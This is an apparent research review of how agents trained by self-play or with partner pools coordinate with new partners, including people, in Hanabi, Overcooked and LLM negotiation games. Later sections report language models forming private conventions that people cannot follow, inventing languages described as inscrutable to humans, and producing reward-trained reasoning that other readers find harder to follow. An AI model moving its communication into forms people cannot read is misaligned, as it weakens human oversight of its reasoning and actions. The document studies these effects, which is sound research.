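People rated off-belief agents higher than the other-play agent, but when paired with a large pool of unrelated bots, the other-play agent averaged 16.4 points and the level 4 off-belief agent 13.5. The correlation between this kind of cross-play score and the human ratings was only 0.05, excluding a bot that played at random. Even agents' scores with human partners had a correlation of only 0.20 with their ratings.

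Obvious mistakes seem to have mattered more. Players could press a button to flag a move they found questionable. In 43% of the cases where they flagged an agent for playing a card, the agent already had enough information to know that the card was unplayable. But the study had too few agents, with too many related differences between them, to show which habit caused a high or low rating.

### Training all the levels together

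K-level reasoning also starts with a random player. Level 1 learns the best reply to it, level 2 the best reply to level 1, and so on. Unlike an off-belief agent, a level 1 agent expects its partner to keep acting at random, so it has no reason to give helpful hints. When Hu and colleagues trained the levels one at a time in 2020, the cross-play score never rose above 7.

Cui and colleagues trained all five levels in parallel for 24 hours, regularly giving each level the latest version of the one below. Compared with their own one-at-a-time version, this raised cross-play from 17.17 to 22.14 and the proxy score from 13.03 to 15.86. A final agent, trained at the same time to play well with all the levels, did even better.

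The likely reason is that a fixed partner gives the next level time to learn its quirks. If the partner is still learning, its early actions are close to random and reveal little beyond the literal hints. To check this, Cui and colleagues trained a network to predict the hidden cards from a level 1 agent's actions. The network predicted less accurately from the actions of versions saved throughout training than from those of the final version alone.

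The researchers describe the final agent's score of 16.59 with the proxy as state of the art. It is higher than the 16.00 they list for level 4 off-belief learning, but lower than the 16.76 given in the original off-belief learning paper. The methods' requirements are a more useful basis for comparison. K-level reasoning doesn't need the list of symmetries that other-play requires, or the simulator that off-belief learning requires, which must be able to start from imagined situations.

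It can still produce private codes. In the lamp game, agents from a closely related method quit at level 1 because they expected a random partner. At higher levels, they adopted an arbitrary lamp code. Unlike Hanabi's hints, which always have a literal meaning, the lamp has none that agents can build on.

### Finding symmetries automatically

The colour symmetries in Hanabi are easy to list, but those of a less clearly structured task may not be. Agents can still develop private codes if a symmetry is missed, and a false symmetry, such as treating all ranks as interchangeable, would stop them from using a real difference that both partners can see.

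In 2020, Hu and colleagues left the automatic discovery of symmetries to later work. Cui and colleagues described it in 2022 as computationally hard and pointed to one earlier method, Ridge Rider, that does not need a list of symmetries. Ridge Rider searches for directions in which the training objective curves by exactly the same amount, since a symmetry produces such directions. Cui and colleagues considered the method extremely compute-intensive and noted that nobody had scaled it to large problems.

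Automatic discovery would save designers from listing a game's symmetries by hand, but it would not supply word meanings. If a program correctly found that all the words in a game were interchangeable, other-play would have no way to choose which word means what.

### Why symmetry can't supply word meanings

Suppose a speaker has n interchangeable words for n equally common objects and uses the word c(x) for object x. Other-play relabels the words at random before they reach the listener, so the listener receives φ(c(x)). Whatever the object, each of the n words is equally likely to arrive:

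p(word | object) = 1/n

The word therefore carries no information about the object, and no listener can be right more than 1/n of the time. In the four-word game, all 24 perfect codes score 25%, including the one people use. Other-play has removed the human code along with every private code. Bullard and colleagues found the same chance-level result when messages carried no penalty and all goals were equally common.

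Off-belief learning reaches the same limit. A level 1 listener is trained as if the speaker chose the word at random, so it ignores the word. The speaker then gains nothing by favoring any word and gives all of them equal probability. A level 2 listener can't learn anything from the words either, so accuracy stays at 25% at every level. With k-level reasoning, chance in training may break the tie between words, but separate runs can break it differently.

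Agents can communicate something with longer messages, because relabelling the words doesn't hide repetition. A three-word message can have five patterns: all the words the same, all different, or one of three pairs matching. That is enough to name four objects, but there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 ways to give each object its own pattern, and relabelling the words doesn't turn one assignment into another. Separate runs could still disagree, and a person would have no reason to think that "ba ba ba" meant the circle.

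So agents have to get the meanings of English words from people, whether through captions, recorded conversations or a partner that has already learned from such data. They can't learn those meanings from the rules of the game alone.

### Human conventions that follow the structure of a task

One reply is that words are not fully interchangeable. Some are shorter or easier to say, some sound alike, and people mention some objects more often than others. Such differences let strangers agree on a code in Bullard and colleagues' game, where messages take different amounts of energy to send. Because people tend to shorten common words, an agent that used its lowest-energy messages for common objects would move closer to human language without seeing any of it.

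The reply is right, but minimizing effort alone usually leaves many codes possible. In the four-word game, suppose that two words are short and two are long, that the circle and square are more common than the star and cross, and that people give the common objects the short words. Only 2 × 2 = 4 of the 24 codes follow this rule. An agent that picks one of these four at random will match the human code on two of the four objects on average, so its accuracy rises from 25% to 50%. Two human examples, one with a short word and one with a long word, are now enough to determine the whole code, instead of three.

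More generally, if the rule divides n words and their objects into k matching groups, the average accuracy is k/n, because random matching within a group gets one word right on average. With 1,000 words divided into ten groups by length, the accuracy is 1%. Such structure can reduce the amount of human data an agent needs, but with a large vocabulary, the agent must still learn most word meanings from that data.

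Similarity has the same weakness. If objects differ in size and signals differ in loudness, a sensible code might match the order of the signals to the order of the objects, but louder could then mean either larger or smaller. If people nearly always choose larger, an agent can't learn that human preference from the symmetry of the game.

The reply is stronger for actions than for words. Hinting at a card a partner can use makes sense to anyone who understands Hanabi, which may be why level 2 agents did better with the human proxy than level 1 agents. But *Off-Belief Learning* acknowledges that its agents don't reproduce how people discard cards, which is meant to be as predictable as possible, or how partners develop conventions during a game.

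Some human conventions are even further from what the rules suggest. Fukushima and Puphal used the off-belief hierarchy to locate conventions in Hanabi, and they studied players whose online community teaches its own hint system. The rules don't make that system the only sensible one, so an agent that has seen neither the players' games nor their teaching material can't know that they use it.

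## Do varied training partners help when the new partner is a person?

Training with varied partners helps agents play with people in Overcooked, the cooperative cooking game where researchers have tested this most directly. An agent trained with 96 simulated partners of different skill levels scored higher in games with 114 people than agents trained by self-play or with an imitation of a person. The benefit depends on how the partners differ. In the card game Hanabi, the evidence comes only from tests with models standing in for people.

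Training with a varied pool of partners can teach an agent to work out a stranger's conventions during the game, though not to know them in advance. Suppose a listener in the four-word game practises with speakers of all 24 codes, and learns after each round which object the speaker meant. With a new speaker, it has a one in four chance of guessing the first word correctly. The second new word has three possible meanings left, the third has two, and the fourth has one. The listener therefore makes at most 4 − (¼ + ⅓ + ½ + 1), or about 1.9, mistakes on average, however long the game lasts. Over 20 rounds, its average score is at least 90%. This works only if the listener gets feedback and the speakers in the pool use different codes.

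### A kitchen for two

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to study cooperation with people. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Each soup they serve earns the pair 20 points. They can't talk, but each can see everything the other does.

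The five standard kitchens cause different problems. In Cramped Room the cooks get in each other's way. In Coordination Ring they share a circular route and will collide unless they go round in the same direction. In Forced Coordination neither cook can make and serve a soup alone.

### Partners cloned from human play

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and divided them into two sets. They trained a network, called a clone, on each set with supervised updates. One clone served as the training partner and the other as the human proxy for testing.

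The agent started by training with a copy of itself, which the program gradually replaced with the fixed clone. The partner pool therefore has only one member. Human data shapes the partner, but the agent learns only from the reward.

When paired with the proxy, the clone-trained agent did clearly better than the agents trained without human data, which did much worse than with their own partners. Sixty people then each played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The clone-trained agent did better than both agents trained without human data in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was significant (p = 0.01 or less), but smaller than with the proxy.

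Carroll and colleagues suspect the advantage shrank because people adapt. In Coordination Ring, a self-play agent usually acted as if its partner would go around the ring in one particular direction, and it kept colliding with the person until they gave way. A clone can't learn to give way, so testing with one exaggerates how much an agent's failure to adapt hurts performance.

Another possible reason for the clone's success is that it acts more erratically than a self-play partner, so the agent practises in a wider range of situations. If so, the clone's resemblance to a person may not matter. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, because an agent from a population that trained together should also be robust but failed in the same way. That check is weak, since agents that train together tend to end up playing alike.

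A single clone also blurs together people who play differently. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022), in *Coordination With Humans Via Strategy Matching*, sorted Carroll and colleagues' recordings by how each pair had divided and ordered the tasks. They fitted one clone to each strategy and trained one agent with each clone. During a game with a new person, the program weights the agents by how well they predict that person's recent moves, then takes the action with the most weighted support. If there are K agents and eₖ is agent k's share of the total prediction error, its weight is

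(1 − eₖ) / (K − 1)

With two agents whose error shares are 25% and 75%, the weights are 75% and 25%. With five agents, even one that predicts perfectly gets only a quarter of the weight, so the formula may be slow to settle on the right strategy.

In a study with 125 people, this method improved team performance in two of the five kitchens and made cooperation more fluent in three, compared with training an agent with a single clone. Separating human strategies seems to help a little, but not in every kitchen.

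### Saving partners before they become good

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, dropped the human recordings and built a large pool of simulated partners. They call the method fictitious co-play:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play, changing only the random seed.
2. Save each agent before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end, which gives 96 partners.
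3. Freeze the partners and train a new agent with them, drawing one at random for each game.

The new agent has a memory, so it can respond to what its partner did earlier in the game. The saved versions, or checkpoints, need no extra training because every agent passes through those stages anyway.

The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game by agents trained with four kinds of partner pool. None of the test partners had appeared in training.

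| What varied in the pool | With the human proxy | With trained partners | With untrained partners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeds only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Seeds and network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Seeds and checkpoints | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Seeds, designs and checkpoints | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

Adding checkpoints more than doubled the score with the human proxy. Different network designs helped only when the pool had no checkpoints.

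Checkpoints probably matter because a half-trained partner, unlike a fully trained one, may stand still or leave a pot half full, so the learner has to notice and do the missing work. Strouse and colleagues found that their human players also rarely moved, behavior that agents trained only with skilled partners would seldom have seen.

The 114 people in the study each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents. Teams scored higher on average with the fictitious co-play agent than with agents trained by self-play, in a population of 32 agents, or with a model trained to imitate people (p < 0.001 for each), and people preferred it to all three. Removing the checkpoints also lowered scores with people, so in this case the result found with the proxy held for people too.

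The comparison with cloned-human training is uneven, since Strouse and colleagues fitted their training clone to half the data from five human games per kitchen, while the 2019 study used half of about 16 games. The newer clones performed better than the earlier ones in three kitchens and worse in two. The result shows that a large simulated pool can beat one clone fitted to a few games, but a pool of good clones might do better still. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

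Their result also strengthens the other explanation for the success of cloned partners. If practice with unskilled simulated partners prepares an agent for people, some of the clone's value may have come from its mistakes.

People differ in their preferences as well as their skill. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) added kitchens with both onions and tomatoes. In one example, a person dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. A fictitious co-play agent still added onions to the person's tomato soup, which made it worthless. All the partners in the agent's training pool had learned from the game's reward, so none were trained to follow a separate preference, such as avoiding onions.

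### Why different seeds may play the same way

Changing the seed changes an agent's starting weights and the random events of training, but not the reward or the learning method, which may lead most runs to the same plan. For example, two cooking agents trained from different seeds may take different routes to the onions but both leave the dishes to someone else. A learner trained with many such agents would still see only one division of labour.

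*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, October 2026) found that when partner pools for Overcooked were built from different seeds, with or without checkpoints, the partners concentrated on fetching onions. Learners trained with these pools never put an onion in a pot when they met new partners, because their training partners had always done that for them.

Researchers can instead reward a pool for being diverse. One method favours partners that spread their choices over many actions, but a measure based on actions can still count two routes to the same onions as variety. Another method measures whether the partners can work together, on the assumption that partners with different conventions will fail. In its simplest form, training maximises

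J(new, new) − β × J(new, old)

where J(new, new) is the new partner's score with its own copy, J(new, old) is its cross-play score with a partner already in the pool, and β sets the size of the penalty.

The penalty can favour a new partner that blocks the old one over a new partner that takes a different route. Suppose the old partner goes clockwise round the Coordination Ring, and any well-matched pair scores 100 points. A new partner that goes anticlockwise scores 100 with a copy of itself and perhaps 40 with the old partner, because the two keep colliding but sometimes get past each other. With β = 1, its total is 100 − 40 = 60. Another new partner also goes clockwise, but it starts each game by turning on the spot and blocks the route unless the other cook does the same. It scores 100 with a copy of itself and 0 with the old partner, so its total is 100.

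The penalty therefore favours a partner that sabotages games with strangers over one that follows a plausible alternative convention. A learner that trains with the saboteur can pick up a secret recognition signal, or learn that cooperating with some partners is impossible, and neither helps it play with a person. One safeguard is to start some training games from situations that a mismatched pair has reached, and reward the new partner for playing well with a copy of itself. This makes it harder for the new partner to tell from the situation whether it is playing with a stranger.

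This kind of pool has had one encouraging test with people. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) compared four agents in Coordination Ring with 25 people. The average score with an expert human partner was 3.25, and only the agent from CoMeDi, the cross-play method, scored significantly higher (p = 0.045). The researchers found that people followed several conventions, and they attribute the agent's success to covering more than one of them. The result needs repeating because the test used a single kitchen and the p-value is close to the usual 0.05 threshold.

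### Partners written as programs

Teiletche and colleagues tried to get more meaningful variety by having a large language model describe the partners in words. Their method has three stages:

1. The model suggests many styles of play, such as a cook who specialises in taking onions to the pot. It then selects the ones it judges most realistic, relevant and specific.
2. The model writes each style as a program. A second check, by a model that can interpret images, compares sample games with the description, and the program goes through further revisions if they don't match.
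3. A learner trains with the finished programs, which stay fixed. It meets the partners it does worst with more often.

The extra practice with difficult partners matters because an average score can hide a complete failure with one partner. A learner that scores 100 with three partners and zero with a fourth still averages 75.

The study used no human players. Its test partners were scripts with distinct styles of play, which the researchers specified in advance without a language model. Across four games, the new method had the highest average score with these partners, although its results overlapped with CoMeDi's in two of the games, including Overcooked. With the most difficult partner in Overcooked, it averaged 31.2 points, compared with 11.2 for CoMeDi and zero for fictitious co-play. But the standard deviation over its five runs was 44.6, which implies near-total failure in some of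 them.

The most useful experiment separates variety from pool size. Teiletche and colleagues always used eight training partners in Overcooked, but varied the number of distinct programs from one to eight, using copies to fill the pool. With one or two distinct programs, every learner failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the worst score rose sharply, and the average improved little beyond four. The amount of training stayed the same, so the gain came from the differences between partners.

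The tests may favour this method because the training and test partners are all scripts with a definite style. Fictitious co-play scored zero with the script it handled worst, although it had done best with people in 2021. A person who sees an empty pot can fetch an onion, whereas a script may keep doing its usual job. Teiletche and colleagues acknowledge that only a human study can confirm whether their kind of variety helps when the partner is a person.

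### Sixteen partners and 24 people

Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo did recruit people for *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (May 2026). Their pool of 16 self-play partners combined checkpoints with a reward for playing differently. The learner's upper level chooses one of five or six skills to suit the partner, and its lower level carries it out. An extra reward favors skills that produce clearly different actions.

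The researchers tested the learner with new self-play partners, a model trained to imitate human play, and 24 people. The people compared it with only one other agent, an older two-level learner trained with the same 16 partners. The table gives average points.

| Kitchen | Older learner, cloned human | Older learner, people | New learner, cloned human | New learner, people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
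| Cramped Room | 93 | 80 | 149 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 66 | 136 | 124 | 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 78 | 46 | 97 | 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 35 | 40 | 44 | 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 25 | 20 | 35 | 35 |

The new learner did better with people in every kitchen. Because both agents practised with the same pool, this is evidence that the learner's design matters, but it doesn't show how much the pool contributed. Ahmad and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores. They report improvements of 22% to 47%, but the averages in their table imply 30% to 75%.

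The human test also left out a simple one-level learner trained with the same pool, even though that learner beat the older two-level agent in all five kitchens when paired with the cloned human. The pool had no partners with hidden preferences, such as a liking for tomatoes, although Ahmad and colleagues discuss earlier work that models human biases this way.

### A Hanabi test with 3,079 human games

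Private conventions are harder to detect in Hanabi than in Overcooked, because players must work out what a hint implies. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) provides a common test of how well agents cope with this.

The researchers collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from an online platform and used them to build human proxies. The players all followed the H-Group conventions, a documented set of hint techniques that people learn and combine. The researchers published only 3,079 of the games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three, to encourage methods that need little human data.

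Other researchers can't download the proxies, so they can't train an agent on the test. They register in advance and get one run of 1,000 games for each number of players. In an optional second test, the agent predicts human moves in unpublished games.

Dizdarević and colleagues built two proxies for each number of players. They first cloned the human games, then improved the clone by self-play, using the same KL penalty as the driving studies to keep it close to a frozen copy of the original clone. The penalty had a weight λ between 0.1 and 0.3, and the self-play loss had a weight of 1 − λ.

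The second step was necessary because a clone is more likely to make a mistake in a position unlike any in its data, and the next position may be even less familiar. Three mistakes end the game with a score of zero. When the three-player clones played with copies of themselves, they scored zero in 70.92% of games on average. After regularised self-play, this fell to 0.27%. With two players, it fell from 14.56% to 0.07%.

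The improvement came with some loss of realism. The proxies predicted 63% of human moves in two-player games and 44% in three-player games, compared with 67% and 51% for the clones.

In a separate experiment with two-player agents, an agent that started as a clone and had no penalty went from predicting 67% of human moves to 33%. It played well with a copy of itself but badly with the clone. With λ at 0.7, the agent still predicted 67% of moves, but it scored zero in 113 of 5,000 games. With λ at 0.2, it predicted 63% and never scored zero.

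### With and without human data

The next table gives average scores with the proxies, out of 25. Agents with limited human data trained on 1,000 of the published games for each number of players. The table leaves out a large language model tested in only 100 games.

| Agent | Human games | Two players | Three players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.0 | Not tested |
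| Trained with a cloned human | 1,000 | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Other-play | None | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Clone improved by regularised self-play | 1,000 | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Plain self-play | None | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| Clone only | 1,000 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Trained with a clone of the large collection | Nearly all | 22.6 | 18.8 |

Off-belief learning, which limits what an agent infers from its partner's hints, had the best two-player score of any agent within the data limit without using any human data. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that current methods can't make good use of small human datasets. This conclusion may be too pessimistic for two players, where the agent trained with a model cloned from human play scored nine points more than plain self-play and came within two points of off-belief learning. The small dataset was much less useful with three players.

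More human data raised the score of clone-trained agents by about three points in two-player games and about seven points in three-player games. Some of this gain may come from familiarity, because the agent with the large dataset trained with a clone built from the same games the researchers used to build the proxies.

Fictitious co-play did only moderately well. Its pool had 144 partners, four checkpoints from each of 36 runs, and it beat plain self-play by about four points with two players and five with three. It scored 6 or less in half of the three-player games. The researchers trained it only once because of the cost, so another run might do better. It probably struggled because every partner came from plain self-play, and each run had its own private hint code. Hanabi allows so many codes that 36 runs are unlikely to include one close to the H-Group's, and checkpoints add less skilled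 versions of the same codes.

An agent can be good at predicting what people will do and still be a bad partner for them. Of the agents with limited data, the clone predicted human moves best in the second test but was by far the worst partner. The agent trained with a clone was one of the worst predictors, yet it was the second-best partner in two-player games. It had learned what to do alongside a person, which may differ from what a person would do.

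### What a human proxy can show

A proxy gives every method the same partner for thousands of games, which would be slow and expensive with people. It can reveal that an agent fails with a particular set of human conventions, but the evidence on how well its scores predict results with people is incomplete.

Dizdarević and colleagues checked that their proxies gave hints about as often as the human players and had similar knowledge of the cards they played. They also went through one game move by move and judged that the proxies followed the H-Group conventions in 88% of moves. These checks suggest that the proxies generally resemble one community of players.

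The choice of proxy can change the scores a great deal. Level 4 off-belief agents averaged 16.76 with the cloned-human proxy of 2021 and 21.04 with the new ones, a difference larger than many of the gaps between methods. The new proxies copied different players and are much less likely to lose a game through their own mistakes, so a low score may partly reflect the fragility of the proxy.

Regularised self-play could also introduce habits that no person has. Where the human games give little guidance, the proxy is freer to adopt whatever works with a copy of itself, and an agent trained by the same method might adopt similar habits. There is no sign so far that shared habits give a large advantage, since the agent trained by this method with 1,000 games scored only 12.8 with two players.

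Proxies respond to earlier moves in a game, but their weights stay fixed, so they don't learn from one game to the next as people do. People also form opinions of their partner. In the 2021 Overcooked study, people delivered about as many soups with the clone-trained agent as with the one from the co-trained population, but they preferred the clone-trained agent (p = 0.003), which a proxy's score would not show.

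In Overcooked, the ranking of methods has carried over from human proxies to real people more consistently than the size of the differences between methods. Carroll and colleagues saw the same overall pattern with people as with the proxy, but it was weaker. In Ahmad and colleagues' study, the new learner outscored the older one in every kitchen, both with people and with the cloned human. However, scores with people were far higher than with the cloned human in Asymmetric Advantages and far lower in Coordination Ring.

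No comparable check exists for the new Hanabi proxies. Dizdarević and colleagues say that validating them requires games with people, and propose comparing how people play with the proxies to how they play with one another. The same people could also play with the off-belief, clone-trained and fictitious co-play agents. This would test whether the methods rank in the same order with the proxies as with people, and researchers can rely on the proxies to choose between methods only if they do.

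## Do these findings hold for large language models?

Some of these findings seem to hold for large language models, but few experiments have tested this. One large language model learned a negotiation game through self-play without imitating any human games, and people could still play with it. In a more competitive version of the same game, the model developed a private convention and almost never reached a deal with people. Since 2025, researchers have also compared many ways of combining supervised and reward training, but mostly in models that solve problems alone.

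Unlike the small networks in earlier experiments, a large language model has already learned what words mean to people. In the four-word game, it would start with all four human words, and self-play could not improve on them. Reward training can still narrow its style, because it reinforces whatever phrasing came with a high score. Where ordinary English leaves a choice open, two copies can also settle on a convention that outsiders don't expect, as the caption speakers did when they gave true sentences private meanings.

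### Negotiating with a copy

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, adapted the 2017 negotiation game about books, hats and balls. The players exchange messages, then each privately submits a list of the items they claim. If the two lists add up to the items available, both players score. Otherwise both get zero. The first player's reward is

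R₁ = X + λY

where X is the player's own points and Y is the partner's. The original game, in which interests partly conflict, has λ = 0. With λ = 1 the game is fully cooperative, and with λ = −1 it is strictly competitive.

The model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It received the rules in English but no sample dialogues. Training repeated three steps for up to ten rounds:

1. Two copies play 500 games, which gives 1,000 records, one from each player's side.
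2. The program keeps the records with above-average scores.
3. Supervised updates train the model to reproduce those records, and the new model plays the next round.

The supervised updates here used the model's own messages, with the reward used only to select which ones to keep. Training used no anchor policy and, in the main experiment, no human data from the game.

| Game and partner | Points before training | Best points during training | Deals before training | Deals after ten rounds |
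| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed, with a copy | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.8% | 96.4% |
| Mixed, with people | 0.8 | 4.9 | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Cooperative, with a copy | 0.7 | 12.1 | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Cooperative, with people | 4.6 | 11.6 | 32.7% | 64.0% |

The gains with people are large, but they come mostly from learning to follow the rules. The model made formatting or procedural errors in 56% of cooperative games before training and in fewer than 1% afterwards. In the mixed game with people, the correlation between training rounds and points was 0.29 across all games, but −0.04 when Liao and colleagues counted only games that ended in a deal. Training therefore led to more deals with people without raising the points earned per deal. The model's best score with people was close to the 4.7 points scored by the imitation-only agent in 2017, although the two studies paid their players differently.

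The cooperative game shows a wider gap between copies and people. After ten rounds, 89.6% of games between copies of the model ended in a Pareto-optimal deal, one that can't be improved for either player without making the other worse off, compared with 38.0% of games with people. The score with people had also peaked and started to fall before the tenth round. By then the model reached a deal in only 64% of its games with people. Since a perfect pair would average 15 points, it probably scored no more than about 10.

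Liao and colleagues attribute some of the failed deals to people who did not read long messages in full. But training had made the cooperative dialogues much longer, and the models often listed exactly what each item was worth to them. In self-play, the model's partner was a copy of itself, which has no trouble with long messages, so the model had little reason to be brief.

In the mixed game, dialogues became shorter and the vocabulary shrank. People could still negotiate with the model, so less varied language is not necessarily harder to understand. In the cooperative game, the vocabulary stayed the same or grew.

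### A private convention in the competitive game

In the strictly competitive version, the model learned to list the items its opponent should receive instead of its own. Suppose there are three books, two hats and one ball, and the players agree that the first gets one book and both hats. The first player should submit (1, 2, 0) and the second (2, 0, 1), which add up to (3, 2, 1). If both players list the other's share, the two lists are swapped and the total is still correct. If only the first player does this, both submit (2, 0, 1), the total is (4, 0, 2), and the deal fails.

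Copies of the model reached more and more deals with each other this way, but in preliminary tests with people, about 95% of games ended without a deal. The model also failed to improve against GPT-4, a stronger model it had not trained with, when tested in 100 games after each round.

Liao and colleagues blame the small number of successful games, which let an undesirable strategy dominate the training data. The scoring may also have contributed. In the cooperative game, swapping the lists usually lowers the pair's total reward, because each player gets items chosen to suit the other. In the strictly competitive game, the two rewards always add up to zero, so swapping the lists doesn't change the total. The instructions told the model in plain English to list its own items, but this did not prevent the private convention.

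### What kept the other messages usable?

Liao and colleagues suggest three explanations for the success of the cooperative and mixed versions. Ten rounds may have been too few for the copies to become dependent on each other, stronger language models may resist drift better, and a model trained on text from many people may behave somewhat like a partner population. They did not test these explanations separately.

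The training method is another possible explanation. It selects from dialogues the model already produces, which may cause less drift than updates that directly increase the reward. Every game also began with the rules in English. A fair test would compare this method with ordinary reward training, using the same model, instructions and number of games.

The researchers tested whether imitation before self-play helps. In the mixed game, they first trained the model on 300 human games from the 2017 study.

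| Training | Points with a copy | Points with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play only, best scores | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Human games only | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Human games, then one round of self-play | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Human games, then two rounds | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Human games, then three rounds | 6.1 | 5.5 |

The combination did best, which is consistent with the advice to imitate first, although the study did not try the reverse order. In a parallel experiment, the model first imitated games generated by GPT-4. Between the second and third rounds of self-play, its score fell from 5.8 to 3.6 with people, but only from 5.8 to 5.6 with a copy of itself. The human tests included 1,175 games across about two dozen versions of the model, or roughly 50 games each if evenly divided, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

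### Language models and new partners

A short search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that trained several language models together and then measured whether unseen models or people could follow their messages. Some related studies show what language models do when they have to communicate with one another.

In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), pairs of models that process text and images played referential games. Human pairs shortened their descriptions over time and developed wording specific to their partner, but the models didn't. The models' wording overlapped as much between players with no shared history as between partners. This suggests that such models don't automatically develop a private language, but also that they may not learn a useful shorthand with a regular human partner.

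In *GlossoGen* (2026), sufficiently capable models invented non-English languages with productive grammatical rules. They did so in a task where they had to handle an emergency together on a limited message budget and could discuss afterwards what had gone wrong. New agents could learn the languages, as could some models too weak to invent one. The study describes the languages as inscrutable, so a language can be learnable by other models without being readable by people.

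*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that messages don't automatically stay readable when agents train for joint performance. It cites the 2019 translation game as an example, so this part of its argument relies on evidence from much smaller networks.

Researchers can also train for useful conventions directly. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) describes work by Vaduguru and colleagues, who used preferences between responses to teach language models to form conventions during a conversation. They aimed to make communication with people more efficient.

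### Can other models follow reward-trained reasoning?

Sullivan and Koller measured readability in models that work alone. They trained three small models to solve school-level maths problems by writing out their reasoning before the answer. One version of each model imitated worked solutions, and the other earned a reward only for the correct final answer. Each version had five runs with different random seeds.

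To test readability, they cut each piece of reasoning off at ten different points and asked other language models to guess the answer it was leading to. The readers didn't see the original question, so they couldn't solve the problem themselves. In a second test, the readers were the four sister runs trained in the same way. This is close to a cross-play test, although the runs read each other's reasoning instead of playing together.

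| Model | Accuracy after reward training | Accuracy after imitation | Readability difference, other models | Readability difference, sister runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

The last two columns summarise the difference across all cut-off points. A negative number means reward-trained reasoning was harder to follow. The signs stayed the same when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy.

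Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts when a task requires new behaviour. That is plausible, but the contrast depends on one of three models and a single dataset, and no people read the reasoning. The sister-run test also favours imitation, because runs that copy the same solutions tend to write alike.

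The paper also contains a proof that limiting language drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This appears to conflict with the earlier finding that a small penalty can choose between equally good conventions at no cost. The difference comes from the definition of drift, which is the average over prompts of

KL(P ‖ π)

where P is the distribution of human reasoning and answers and π is the model's. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes the same reasoning but gives the wrong answer with probability ε. The drift is then

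0.9 log [0.9 / (1 − ε)] + 0.1 log (0.1 / ε)

This is 0.37 when ε is one in a thousand and 1.06 when it is one in a million, and it grows without limit as errors disappear. The model's reasoning is as readable as before. Sullivan and Koller count such changes as language drift, but the proof doesn't show that readable language must reduce reward.

Some practical evidence suggests that making a model's language easier for humans to read can reduce its performance. According to Sullivan and Koller, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 reasoning model, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Penalising this made the text more readable but harmed performance.

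### Supervised training before or after reward training

Many recent studies compare schedules for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as supervised and reward training are usually called in large language models. The supervised examples are typically worked solutions from a stronger model, often DeepSeek-R1, rather than human conversations, and the model is rewarded for correct answers.

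*SRFT* (2025) compared supervised training before and after reward training and found that it worked better before. After reward training, the model's choices were much less varied, and it could learn only a limited amount from the examples. Supervised training also worked better first in the small referential games, although the likely cause there was conflicting word meanings.

The size of the weight updates may also matter. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that supervised training changed the weights much more than reward training did. The paper suggests that these larger changes may overwrite what the model learned from the reward, and that the result might reverse if reward training made the larger changes.

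Supervised training can also cause forgetting when it comes before reward training. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, tested models on problems unlike those in the training data. Performance often peaked early in supervised training and then fell. Later reward training recovered much of the loss but usually didn't exceed the early peak. It worked only if supervised training had stopped within a certain range.

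The source of the examples also matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Gemma model that imitated solutions from a Qwen model forgot more than another Qwen model did. One supervised model still beat the reward-trained models on a difficult science test, so supervised training doesn't always generalise worse.

### Fading the examples out

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, introduced CHORD, which combines both kinds of training in one loss:

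(1 − μ) × reward loss + μ × imitation loss

Ordinary supervised training followed by reward training is the special case in which μ starts at 1 and drops to 0. Alternating schedules switch μ back and forth. CHORD lowers it from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps and then keeps it there. This is equivalent to lowering α, the imitation weight in the earlier combined losses, from 9 to about 0.05.

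In the maths experiments, the fading schedule earned more reward than fixed values of 0.02, 0.1 or 0.5. On one set of competition problems, it scored 60.8%, compared with 52.1% for reward training alone and 58.4% for the best version of supervised training followed by reward training. But on a broader test of knowledge and reasoning, the fading schedule scored 43.3%, below the two-stage version's 51.3%.

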